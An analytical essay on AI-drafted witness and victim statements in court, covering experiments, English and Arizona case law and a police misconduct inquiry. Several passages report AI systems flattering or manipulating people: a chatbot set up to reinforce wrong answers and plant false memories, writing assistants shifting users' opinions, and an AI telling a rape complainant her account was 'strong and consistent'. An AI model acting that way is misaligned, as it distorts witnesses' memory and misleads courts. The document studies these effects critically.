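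The obvious objection is that a tired or distressed person will skim the draft and sign it. Research on other kinds of writing gives this some support. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Good AI drafts cut their working time by more than half, but the beginners could still miss subtle mistakes or get stuck on the draft's wording. Unlike many victims, they were not upset or describing a traumatic event in their own lives.

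Professional responsibility makes people more careful, but that care takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the AI's text across 24 cases, yet reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the contents and had to verify everything. A victim doesn't have a physician's training and may assume that the police have already checked the text.

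A defender of AI drafting can reply that victims already sign statements that officers have written, usually after a single read-through. But that practice is weak too. In the Kent case, the trial collapsed even though the woman had the draft in advance, spent hours on it with the officer and changed much of it. A better answer is to change what the victim has to do.

The simplest improvement is to start with the victim's own words. On the RTI International podcast, Adams advised officers to make their own notes or recording first, let the AI shape that material, and then edit every sentence themselves. For a VPS, the officer would ask the victim about the effects of the crime and record her answers. The software would draft only from those answers and link each sentence to the matching part of the recording. The officer would delete any sentence without a match before the victim saw the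 draft. This would have removed the details about the aunt's quiet street and the clear weather, which a victim might easily have left in because they sounded harmless.

The officer could then read the draft aloud, one sentence at a time, and ask the victim how she would put it, which is harder to answer without thinking than "Is that right?" The officer should check words about severity most carefully. If the draft includes "constantly", the officer should ask how often. The statement usually doesn't have to be finished in one sitting, so the victim could take the draft home and sign it the following week.

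None of the studies above tested a check like this with victims, but it is reasonable to guess that it would work. It would catch invented facts more reliably than a slightly exaggerated account of fear, because a frightened person may sincerely accept a stronger word than she would have chosen. An officer who did all this might save no time compared with writing the statement by hand, so helping people who struggle with writing is a better reason for AI drafting than the Derbyshire commissioner's argument about demand.

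## The view that AI should not compose witness evidence at all

Supporters of a stricter view would bar AI from composing any part of a witness's evidence, even if the officer means well and the victim checks every line. They start from the case of a victim who sincerely accepts a stronger word than she would have chosen, so their argument doesn't depend on the software making anything up.

Suppose a victim says, "I'm all right most days, but I won't do the stairs in the dark." An officer asks Copilot for a clear, neutral version and gets "I continue to experience significant anxiety, particularly at night." The victim reads it and agrees, because it's true. But it leaves out that she is all right most days and that she won't do the stairs in the dark, which was the best sign that she was describing something real. Both details would have helped a judge to assess the harm. The new version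 also calls her anxiety "significant", a measure of severity she never gave.

The loss grows if many statements come from the same program. A judge learns something from the differences between victims, and those differences are harder to see if every victim is described as continuing to experience significant anxiety. Judges would probably start to discount such statements, including the honest ones, and could be just as suspicious of a raw and eloquent statement that a victim wrote herself. In *Gibson*, the sentencing judge seems to have relied on only two facts from the VPS, so anything else the victim wanted the court to know counted for very little.

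The victim also has an interest in the statement being in her own words, whether or not it affects the offender's sentence. A VPS may be her only chance to tell the court, and the offender, what he did to her. If Copilot chose the words, she has partly lost that chance, even if every fact is right. A woman whose partner attacked her may want to say something that a drafter would cut, such as that she still misses him.

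Police officers have always rewritten what victims tell them, so supporters of the strict view need to explain why using a program is worse. One answer is that the officer heard the victim and can be asked in court what she said, whereas nobody can usefully ask Copilot why it chose the word "significant". That answer is weaker if the police recorded the interview, because anyone can then compare the recording with the statement. A better answer is that readers can usually recognise an officer's stiff prose, but Copilot can write convincingly as a distressed woman, and a reader may take the style as evidence of distress.

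### Experiments on memory and wording

Several experiments have examined whether AI help changes what people write or remember, though they did not involve crime victims. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces that drew on their own cultures, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and also changed its content, although nobody had told the software to do this. Supporters of the strict view predict this kind of drift, and here it affected people whose usual way of writing differed from the model's.

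Reading an AI draft may also change a witness's memory. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, some discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The summaries and chatbots gave information that was either accurate or slightly false. People who read a false summary had more false memories than the control group, and people who talked to a chatbot that gave false information had even more. A victim reading a draft of her own statement is in a similar position to the people who read a summary. But the researchers planted the errors on purpose, and people can misremember an article they have just read much more easily than months of their own poor sleep.

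An earlier study came closer to a police interview. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. Some participants answered a survey, some a scripted chatbot, and some a chatbot running on a language model. The last group formed over three times as many false memories as a control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their responses to the misleading questions, and the false memories had not faded a week later. The researchers had set up the chatbot to agree with wrong answers and reinforce them, so the result is evidence of the risk of combining leading questions with flattery, and an officer who uploads a finished interview to Copilot doesn't expose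 the victim to either.

AI writing assistants can also shift the opinions people express. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

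Together these studies make the strict view's central worry plausible, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a VPS. Researchers could test this more directly by giving victims either their own transcribed words or an AI-tidied version to check and sign, then asking them a month later, without the document, how the crime had affected them. If the answers of victims given the AI-tidied version had moved towards its wording, a line-by-line check would not be enough.

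### The Civil Justice Council's recommendation

The closest thing to an official version of the strict view comes from the civil courts. The Civil Justice Council advises the Lord Chancellor, the judiciary and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules. According to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the Council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents. The group published an interim report in February 2026 and a final report with 15 recommendations in October.

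The proposal on witness statements covers witnesses of fact, who give evidence about what they saw, did or experienced. Each would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The headline is slightly misleading, because the declaration would mostly keep AI-written evidence out of court rather than allow it with a label.

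The working group wanted to protect the integrity of witnesses' evidence and, in particular, "to ensure that the evidence is given in their own words." It stressed that its concern was the result, not the tool. Carolino reports that the declaration would not rule out any particular AI product. A witness could presumably use ChatGPT to correct her spelling and still sign, but not if it had also written her a paragraph about her fear. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) had treated transcription and spell-checking as needing no declaration, and both should pass the final test if they don't change the substance.

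The rules for other documents would be lighter. Lawyers would not have to declare AI help with written arguments, because they already answer for the accuracy of what they submit. Statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves would not face a new rule either, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact. Expert witnesses could use AI to generate part of a report, but they would have to give enough detail for the other side to test it. It makes sense to treat experts differently, because rewording is less likely to distort an expert's reasoning than a witness's memory.

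The interim proposal had been more explicit about wording. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that it would have excluded AI from "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" a witness's evidence for trial. The ban on rephrasing would cover the sentence about significant anxiety, and the ban on diluting would protect a defendant's witness, or a victim, whose software made the account milder. Some respondents to the consultation also feared that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

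Civil courts already expected witnesses to use their own words, and the law firm CMS points to two practice directions that require this of trial statements. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that a lawyer who drafts a statement should not go beyond the record of what the witness said. Software makes it harder to tell whether anyone has kept to these rules. In *Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court case from April 2026, the defendant and his former wife said they had written their statements in Word and then used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. The law firm Reed Smith recounts in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* that the court questioned whether the words were theirs. They may have been telling the truth, but they no longer had the original drafts and so had no good way to prove it.

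None of this binds criminal courts, which have their own rules and rule committee. The Council's statutory job is to keep the civil justice system under review, and even in civil cases the recommendation has no force until the civil rule committee adopts it.

The declaration would also need changing to work for a VPS. In a civil case, the witness signs and usually knows how she and her lawyer prepared the statement. A victim who didn't know that an officer had used Copilot could sign the Council's declaration in good faith even though it was false. A criminal version would need a second declaration from the officer.

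### The rape trial at Lewes Crown Court

In June 2026, three months before *Gibson*, the Court of Appeal dealt with a witness who had used AI without any police involvement. The case, *R v FGD* (2026), concerned a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, and the judges withheld anything that might identify the people in it.

The complainant and the defendant had had casual, consensual sex before, but the complainant had ended this some weeks before the night in question. The complainant had taken alcohol and drugs that night. The prosecution argued that the complainant would not have consented and was in no state to do so, and that the defendant could see this. He denied penetration and argued in the alternative that the complainant had consented. The complainant was the only prosecution witness.

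During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and came back the next day with screenshots. The prosecution wanted to put these before the jury. The defence asked for the whole phone, and the recorder, a part-time judge, ordered a full download and adjourned the trial for some days.

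The phone contained two documents that nobody had been looking for. They summarised the complainant's account of the night and set out 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer, with suggested answers, under headings such as consent, physical evidence and the complainant's behaviour afterwards. The complainant explained, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it had, although the judges never saw the prompts.

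The text was kind in tone, with advice that the complainant have someone with them while they read it and a promise to gather everything they had shared "so that you can see how strong and consistent your account actually is." This resembles the agreeable chatbot's replies in the false-memory experiment, even though it sounds like ordinary reassurance. A witness who has just read that their account is consistent has less reason to look for inconsistencies.

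English law forbids training witnesses in their evidence, although someone may explain to them how a court works. The leading case is *Momodou and Limani* (2005), in which the court warned that "an honest witness may alter the emphasis of his evidence" to fit what seems a better or more accurate version. The case did not concern AI, but the strict view makes a similar argument about drafting, that the emphasis of evidence can change without anybody lying.

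The recorder at Lewes decided that the documents amounted to coaching, whether a person or a program had produced them. Prosecuting counsel seemed to concede that the case could not continue. The recorder then stayed (halted) the proceedings because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. The defence had argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's.

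The prosecution appealed and won. The Court of Appeal agreed that a judge can halt a trial over something a third party has done, but called this an exceptional last resort. In *Momodou*, where a company had arranged improper training for prosecution witnesses, the trial judge let the case against the two appellants continue and severely criticised the training in front of the jury. The Lewes recorder had not explained why a similar warning would not have been enough.

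Two facts counted heavily against halting the trial. First, the complainant's main evidence was a police interview, apparently recorded years before they used AI, so only their answers in cross-examination were in doubt. Second, the coaching left a complete written record. Human coaching usually takes place in private, and a court may never find out what the coach suggested, but here the jury could read every suggested answer and compare it with what the complainant had said in the witness box. The judges reversed the ruling and directed that the retrial take place as early as possible.

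The outcome weighs against the view that contact with AI ruins evidence. The judges thought the trial process could deal with the AI's involvement because the jury would have an untouched account and a record of what the software had added. A VPS may come with neither, and if Copilot has rewritten the only account of the months after the crime, there is nothing to compare its version with. A sentencing hearing also has no jury to watch the victim answer questions, and the defence may be reluctant to cross-examine her about her sleep. The reasoning in *FGD* therefore supports keeping recordings and prompts, as the previous section proposed, and supports the strict view where the police have kept neither.

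The judges also said that lawyers and police should firmly discourage witnesses on either side from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding such evidence. They warned that complainants in sexual cases who use AI may give the defence a reason to look into their online activity, and may expose personal information that they never expected to become public. The judges were uneasy about how much of the phone the recorder had ordered the police to copy, though they accepted that the copying had produced highly relevant documents.

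They noted the Civil Justice Council's consultation and suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the CPS and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee might consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. They thought the Lewes case was "unlikely to be an isolated example."

### Two readings of "in this way"

If "in this way" is read broadly, the *Gibson* judges banned officers from having AI write a witness's evidence. Dolan and Hill favour a narrower reading, under which the judges banned officers only from having AI write a statement to raise the sentence.

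The best argument for the broad reading is that the judges were talking about witness statements "of any kind". Police take most of these long before anyone is convicted, so a ban that covered only attempts to raise a sentence would almost never apply to them. The judges must therefore have meant something wider, and AI composition is an obvious candidate.

The judges could also have meant any statement that an officer has had written to secure a result, whether a longer sentence or a conviction. This reading fits the words "of any kind" equally well. It also fits the judges' introductory words, "We need hardly say", because no officer should need telling that evidence must not be written to order. It is far less obvious that software may never draft a statement from an accurate recording, when Hertfordshire had piloted exactly that and a working group of judges and lawyers had spent more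 than a year on the civil version of the question. *FGD* also supports this reading, because a court that has just invited three bodies to consider regulation probably doesn't think that the law already contains a complete ban, although different judges may have seen it differently.

The narrow reading, in this slightly wider form, is therefore more likely what the judges meant. A police force would still be unwise to rely on it. If a later court prefers the broad reading, the prosecution could lose a statement it needs for a conviction, and drafting with AI saves too little time to justify that risk.

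### Enforcing a ban, and victims who need help

A strict rule would also have to be workable. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members represent injured claimants, agreed in its response to the Civil Justice Council's consultation that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, and it wanted AI limited to basic functions such as correcting grammar and spelling. But it opposed a compulsory declaration, as reported in Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, because it feared that side disputes about whether a witness had used AI would add cost and delay. It preferred guidance to rules. It also pointed out that a witness may rely on documents that someone else produced with AI.

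The word "influenced" is a particular problem. Lawyers worry that it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Suppose a victim asks a chatbot why her heart races in supermarkets, learns the term "panic attack" and uses it in her VPS. AI has influenced the content, but a leaflet from her GP might have done the same, and it would be absurd to treat her statement as improper. "Composed" would be a better test than "influenced", though it would miss some of the subtler effects that the experiments found.

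AI use is also hard to detect. The police supervisors in the New Hampshire study could not tell which reports AI had helped to write, and a judge would probably do no better with a VPS. But a ban is easier to enforce on police officers than on the public, because a force can control which programs its officers use and log their prompts. A ban is also simpler in one respect than a rule about motives, because an investigator needs to show only that the officer had software compose the statement. A rule about motives would also require the investigator to work out what the officer was trying to achieve, and few officers will write that down as plainly as the one in *Gibson* did.

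A ban could harm victims who need help making a statement, but it would leave some kinds of help available. An officer could record a woman who can't read or write well and read the transcript back to her. The officer with dyslexia in Hertfordshire would also keep much of the software's benefit, since a transcript would still replace typed notes. A victim who speaks little English could make her statement in her first language, and the police could keep the original beside the translation. APIL saw some use for AI translation in civil cases if both sides can check it, and the same condition would make sense here.

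Witnesses who cannot speak because of a disability are a harder case for this view. Some communicate through devices that predict their next word, and newer devices may suggest whole sentences. A literal ban on AI composition would silence these witnesses or force them to spell out every letter. They need an exception, preferably with someone present who knows how they communicate and can confirm that they chose the sentence rather than merely accepting it.

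A victim's own words can also mislead. An officer could ask Copilot to pick the ten saddest sentences from a two-hour interview and put them in the most effective order. The victim would have said every word, and the AI would have composed nothing, at least in the ordinary sense. But the statement could leave out the sister who came to stay and all the days when the victim felt fine. The strict view therefore needs Dolan and Hill's rule about purpose as well as its own rule about wording, and somebody has to ask the victim what is missing.

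## Whether an emotive statement changes the sentence

The Court of Appeal found that the Copilot statement had not increased Gibson's sentence, mainly because the sentencing judge had used only two facts from it, and both were also in the interview. This is good evidence about the judge's reasoning but weaker evidence about the judge's reactions, because people are not very good at observing their own reactions.

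A judge's reasons can show why they chose a harm category, but rarely why the sentence was 44 months rather than 41. If a moving statement affects the sentence without anyone noticing, the effect is likely to be a difference of a few months like this. An overwritten statement could also shorten the sentence, if it annoys the judge and makes them doubt fear that was real.

### What a finding of serious distress can add

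Under the Sentencing Council's guideline on threats with a bladed article, an offence that causes serious alarm or distress falls in the higher harm category. Suppose a man threatens his neighbour with a kitchen knife and pleads guilty at the first opportunity. Courts have long reduced sentences by one third for such a plea. The table uses invented round numbers to show the arithmetic, and the example does not reconstruct Gibson's sentence.

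| | Lower harm category | Higher harm category |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point before the plea | 12 months | 24 months |
| Range before the plea | 6 to 18 months | 18 to 36 months |
| Starting point after one third off | 8 months | 16 months |
| Range after one third off | 4 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

A finding of serious distress doubles the starting point in this example. The plea narrows the gap from 12 months to 8, because the reduction is a proportion of the sentence. With a later plea and a reduction of one quarter, the starting points would fall to 9 and 18 months. Before the plea, the two ranges meet at 18 months, so a bad case in the lower category can get the same sentence as a mild one in the higher.

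The extra months can also have no effect on the total when there are several offences. If the man is serving 30 months for an injury and the knife sentence runs at the same time, he serves 30 months whether the knife sentence is 8 months or 16, unless the judge increased the longer sentence to reflect the threat. An appeal court looking only at the total would have trouble telling whether a false finding of distress had affected it.

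An embellished statement is therefore most dangerous when the threat is the main offence and the victim's fear is real but hard to measure. A judge can find serious distress without the embellishment if she told the police that she thought she was about to die, but Copilot's adjectives could determine the category if she told them she was "a bit shaken up".

### Experiments with mock jurors

Much of the experimental research concerns American death penalty cases, in which a jury usually chooses between death and life in prison. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed victim impact evidence at sentencing in these cases, and psychologists then tested how it affected jurors.

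Paternoster and Deise (2011), in *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, randomly assigned people eligible for jury service to watch a recorded sentencing hearing with or without the victim impact evidence. Those who saw the evidence were more likely to choose a death sentence. They also felt more warmly towards the victim and the victim's family, which may explain the difference in their sentencing choices.

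The type of emotion seems to matter. Nuñez, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements on Mock Jurors' Sentencing Decisions in a Capital Trial*, found that angry statements made mock jurors more likely to choose the death penalty, while sad ones did not. If that applied to English judges, asking Copilot for tears, as the officer did, would be less likely to lead to a harsher sentence than asking for anger.

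The findings from mock jurors may not apply to English judges. A mock juror sees one case, has no other sentences to compare it with and chooses between two extreme outcomes, whereas an English judge sentences people every week, follows a guideline, chooses a number of months and has to explain the choice in public. Most of these experiments also compare a statement with no statement. Gibson's victim could have made an honest VPS, so the relevant comparison in his case is between a plain statement and an overwritten one with the same facts.

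### Studies of real sentences

Research on real sentences gives much less reason to worry. In *The Effects of Victim Impact Statements on Sentencing Decisions*, Davis and Smith (1994) randomly assigned 293 victims of robbery, assault and burglary in the Bronx to three groups. Interviewers prepared impact statements for the first group, which went to the officials handling the case. They interviewed the second group without preparing statements, and recorded little more than contact details for the third. The statements had no detectable effect on sentences. Davis and Smith thought officials already had settled ways of deciding cases, which left little room for information about the victim.

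Erez and Tontodonato (1990), in *The Effect of Victim Participation in Sentencing on Sentence Outcome*, studied 500 felony cases in Ohio. Offenders were more likely to get prison rather than probation when the victim had made a statement, but the statements did not affect the length of prison sentences. Victims were not randomly assigned to make statements, and those who have suffered more may be more likely to make one. Statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

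The Bronx experiment has the better design, but it can't show what happened in *Gibson*. Its statements were ordinary summaries of harm, not written to get the highest sentence. A statement that officials barely read can't influence them much, whereas English judges have to consider a VPS. An average effect of zero could also result from statements raising some sentences and lowering others.

A recent case shows that a VPS can be used to argue for a lower sentence. In December 2025 a judge in Cambridge gave Martyn Johnson a one-year conditional discharge for each of two stalking offences, so he would be punished only if he offended again within the year. The Solicitor General challenged the sentence as unduly lenient and argued that the judge had relied too much on the VPS and on the time Johnson had spent in custody, according to the judgment published by Open Court Data.

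### Can judges ignore what they have read?

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), the American researchers Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this by giving 265 judges short written cases. Only some of the judges also saw information they were legally required to disregard, so any difference between the groups showed the effect of that information.

Judges often failed to ignore information they were supposed to disregard. A privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client affected their decisions, and so did a rape complainant's sexual history and, in a sentencing case, information that the government had promised not to use against the defendant. But they did disregard a confession that the police had obtained improperly, and the results of a search did not affect their view of whether the police had been entitled to carry it out.

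The confession result is mildly encouraging for *Gibson*, because both involved police misconduct. Judges may find it easier to put material aside when they disapprove of how the police got it, but that helps only if they know what the police did.

*Heart Versus Head* (2015), a later paper by the same researchers, looked at emotion more directly. It reports experiments with more than 1,800 judges, who read cases in which the facts stayed the same but one person was made more or less likeable. In one case, a man had entered the United States using a false visa. Some judges read that he wanted to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, and others that he was working for a drug cartel. His motive had no bearing on the legal question, but judges who read about the daughter were more likely to rule in his favour.

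The experiments were written exercises that took a few minutes, with no legal argument and nobody facing prison. Real judges have more time and more to lose from a mistake. Still, the experiments make it hard to treat a judge's reasons as proof that the rest of a statement had no effect. The *Gibson* finding is probably right, since the two facts were alarming enough on their own, but it deserves less confidence than "had not increased the sentence" suggests.

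Researchers could run a better test cheaply by giving judges the same case with either a plain VPS or a version that Copilot had rewritten using the officer's prompt, and asking for a sentence. Telling half the judges in each group about the software would also show whether a declaration helps.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

Eight days after *Gibson*, an American appeal court reached the opposite result. The case began on 13 November 2021, when Gabriel Horcasitas and Christopher Pelkey stopped at the same red light in Arizona. According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. Pelkey was 37 and had served in the US Army.

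Horcasitas claimed self-defence. A first jury convicted him, but those verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in March 2025.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had trouble writing her own victim impact statement, so she and her husband decided to use AI to let her brother "speak" instead. Wales wrote the script, and the AI supplied his face and voice. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, was hesitant when she heard about the video the night before the hearing, but changed her mind after watching it. Gattuso expected it to affect everyone in the room, including Horcasitas.

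The judge, Todd Lang, saw the video last, after a lot of other material about Pelkey. Nearly 50 people had sent written statements, and ten spoke at the hearing on 1 May 2025 while a slideshow showed Pelkey with his family, according to Martinson (2025) in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

The video opened with the AI figure explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The figure thanked the people who had come, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two of them probably could have been friends. It added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also contained real footage of Pelkey.

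Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and thought it fitted the character he had heard about that day. He then compared the video with the family's wishes, in remarks that PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes at length. He told the relatives that they had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it." He added that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum.

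Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. The defence had asked for seven and the prosecution for nine. Ten and a half years was the presumptive term, the normal sentence for the offence in Arizona, and the most Lang could give because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors. The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* repeated a local report that the sentence was a year more than prosecutors wanted, but by the appeal court's figures, the difference was eighteen months.

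### Why the Arizona court ordered a new sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of appeal within hours. On appeal, the defence argued that the lifelike figure gave invented words undeserved authority. The state and Pelkey's family replied that the video was clearly labelled as his sister's work and was like any other video shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and the script matched something he had written, which another brother had read out in court.

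Three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but cancelled the sentence and ordered a new one. They compared the AI video of Pelkey with photographs shown at the sentencing hearing in *State v. Rose*, a case about the murder of a police officer. Those photographs, of the officer's children at his grave, had come close to being too prejudicial. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the judges' conclusion: "The AI video crossed that line." The photographs showed a real event, while the video showed Pelkey giving a speech he never made.

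The judges objected that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between Wales's belief about what her brother would have wanted and his own voice. They did not object to her telling the court what she believed. If she had read the script aloud, everyone would have understood that it was her opinion of him. The announcement at the start did not solve this, partly because the figure went on to call itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. The real footage was allowed.

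*Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, a post on Libertarian Guide, defends AI statements, arguing that victim impact evidence exists to give the sentencing judge a glimpse of the person who died and that an AI video builds on older ways of doing this. Wales made a similar comparison with photography, which courts also took years to accept. The argument is fairly strong for showing what Pelkey looked like or how he laughed, but weak for presenting his opinion of the man who killed him, because nobody had a record of that opinion.

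Lang imposed the maximum sentence, so without the video he could only have given the same sentence or a lower one. If the video affected the sentence at all, it must have raised it, even though the AI figure forgave Horcasitas. It may have done so by making Pelkey so likeable that his death seemed a greater loss, which would fit what Paternoster and Deise found with mock jurors.

The appeal judges accepted that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that there was "no question it played a role." That was enough to meet the stricter test of fundamental error, which applied because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*.

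Wales thinks the judge has been treated unfairly. She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the extract from his remarks in the opinion refers to it several times. She plans to read the same script herself at the new hearing, and Gault reports that Lang will again decide the sentence. If he gives ten and a half years again, that won't show that the video made no difference the first time, because he will still have seen it.

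### Comparing the two rulings

The sentence stood in the case where a police officer secretly had software write a victim's evidence to get the highest sentence, but it did not stand where a grieving sister, Wales, showed a video that openly declared its use of AI. At first these results look the wrong way round. Wales also wanted to sway the judge, as she readily told Gault, but a relative at an American sentencing hearing is allowed to try to do that, while a police officer preparing evidence is not.

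The cases differ in how the sentencing judges used the material. Gibson's judge relied on two facts and apparently distrusted the rest, while Lang praised the video and treated the forgiveness in it as Pelkey's own. An appeal court could check the balaclava detail against a transcript, but it could check Pelkey's forgiveness only against his sister's belief and the older statement his brother had read.

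Knowing about the AI did not stop it from affecting Lang. The figure was identified as AI in its first few words, but he still called its forgiveness genuine. The English judge may not have known about Copilot and seems to have done better, perhaps because bad writing puts people on guard in a way that a friendly face doesn't. This comparison of two judges proves very little, but it is a reason to doubt that labelling an AI-drafted VPS would be enough to make a judge cautious.

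The English judges asked whether the statement had increased the sentence, and were satisfied that it had not, while the Arizona judges asked whether the video's role had made the hearing unfair. The Arizona judges did not need to measure the video's effect on the sentence. Horcasitas might well have lost under the English test, since he had received the normal sentence for his crime. Gibson might still have lost in Arizona, because his judge had not visibly relied on anything the software added.

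### Should a tainted statement matter if it changed nothing?

The argument for correcting only affected sentences is that a sentence should fit the crime and the offender, and an officer's later misconduct changes neither. If 44 months was right for what Gibson did, taking six months off would give him a benefit he hadn't earned. It would also harm the victim, who may have known nothing about the prompt.

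A new hearing also burdens victims and their families. Wales and her family have spent five years in and out of courtrooms, and she will have to travel from New York to Arizona to go through the sentencing again. It would be hard to justify asking the same of a victim of domestic abuse when the new sentence would probably be the same length. The officer can be disciplined, and if necessary prosecuted, without involving the victim.

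The argument against a rule based on the statement's effect is that it gives the police very little reason to behave. The statement may help to get a longer sentence if nobody finds the prompt, and even if somebody does, the sentence stands unless the offender can show that the statement made a difference. He can't know what influenced the judge, and research on judges makes this problem worse because it suggests that a statement may affect the sentence even when the judge's reasons show no sign of it. Discipline deters misconduct only if forces look for it, and an officer's managers may not want to find it.

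Another argument, separate from deterrence, is that a court that passes sentence after the state has manufactured evidence lends its authority to the process, even if the evidence had no effect. English law already recognises this in extreme cases, where judges can halt a prosecution because continuing would offend the court's sense of justice, even though the defendant could still have a fair trial. But that is a drastic remedy, and a document written after the crime would be an absurd reason to free a man who had admitted seriously injuring someone.

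Canada has a middle course. In *R v Nasogaluak* (2010), police officers broke a drunk driver's ribs while arresting him, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge could take such misconduct into account when choosing a sentence. A small reduction would give the police a reason to prepare a VPS carefully. But a reduction is easier to defend when the police have injured the offender. In *Gibson* the statement may have wronged the victim at least as much as the offender, and a shorter sentence for her attacker would not help her.

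A more promising approach is to shift the burden of proof to the prosecution when the state has manufactured part of a victim's evidence. The prosecution would have to satisfy the court that this part did not affect the sentence. If it couldn't, a different judge would resentence the offender without the statement, and the victim could choose whether to make a new one in her own words. No offender would get an automatic reduction, and a correct sentence would stand if the prosecution could show why it was correct.

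The Court of Appeal encouraged a similar approach to trials in *FGD*, the rape case with the AI-written practice questions. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* reports that the judges wanted lawyers on both sides to "raise and explore all the ways" a trial could deal with possible prejudice before anyone halted it. A judge who learns about a prompt before sentencing has easier options, since the prosecution can withdraw the statement and the victim can make another.

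Gibson would quite possibly have lost under this rule too. The rule would matter more to an offender whose judge had praised the statement or had not explained what evidence of distress he accepted.

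## How many other cases are affected and how police and prosecutors responded

Nobody has publicly identified an offender in that position, but there may be some. Dolan and Hill say the officer in *Gibson* was also under investigation over other cases. Derbyshire Police are investigating an officer over allegations that sound very similar.

### The criminal investigation in Derbyshire

The Financial Times revealed the Derbyshire investigation in mid-June 2026, and *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* (Murphy-Johns, 2026) summarised its report for the Press Association. The force confirmed that it had opened a criminal investigation into an allegation that an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". It had taken the officer off frontline duties but had not arrested anyone. According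 to *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (Police Professional, 2026), the force did not disclose the officer's name or role, or give any detail of the suspected misconduct.

Perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove that the defendant did something that tended to pervert the course of justice, and intended to do so. Careless use of a chatbot would not be enough. A prompt like the one in *Gibson* would be strong evidence of an intention to influence a sentence, though a defence lawyer could argue that the officer believed the statement was entirely true and only wanted the court to take the victim seriously.

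Irish Legal News' *England* gives the most detailed account of the allegations, based on unnamed sources. They allege that the officer, a detective, used an AI chatbot to prepare victims' statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to maximise the impact of the statements and to produce material likely to support a decision to charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to get outcomes he believed were justified. If that is true, it might explain how an officer who would never plant a knife could persuade himself that fabricating evidence with a chatbot was different, though it would not excuse doing so.

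The detective had worked on several rape investigations, and Irish Legal News reports that some rape convictions are under review. The CPS has confirmed that it is in contact with defence teams and courts about cases that the officer's conduct may have affected. It has not disclosed how many cases are involved.

An embellished VPS would not normally cause a wrongful conviction, because the judge considers it only after the defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted. The alleged case summaries are more worrying because prosecutors normally charge a suspect only if the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction. A summary that makes a weak case look strong could therefore put someone on trial who should not have been charged.

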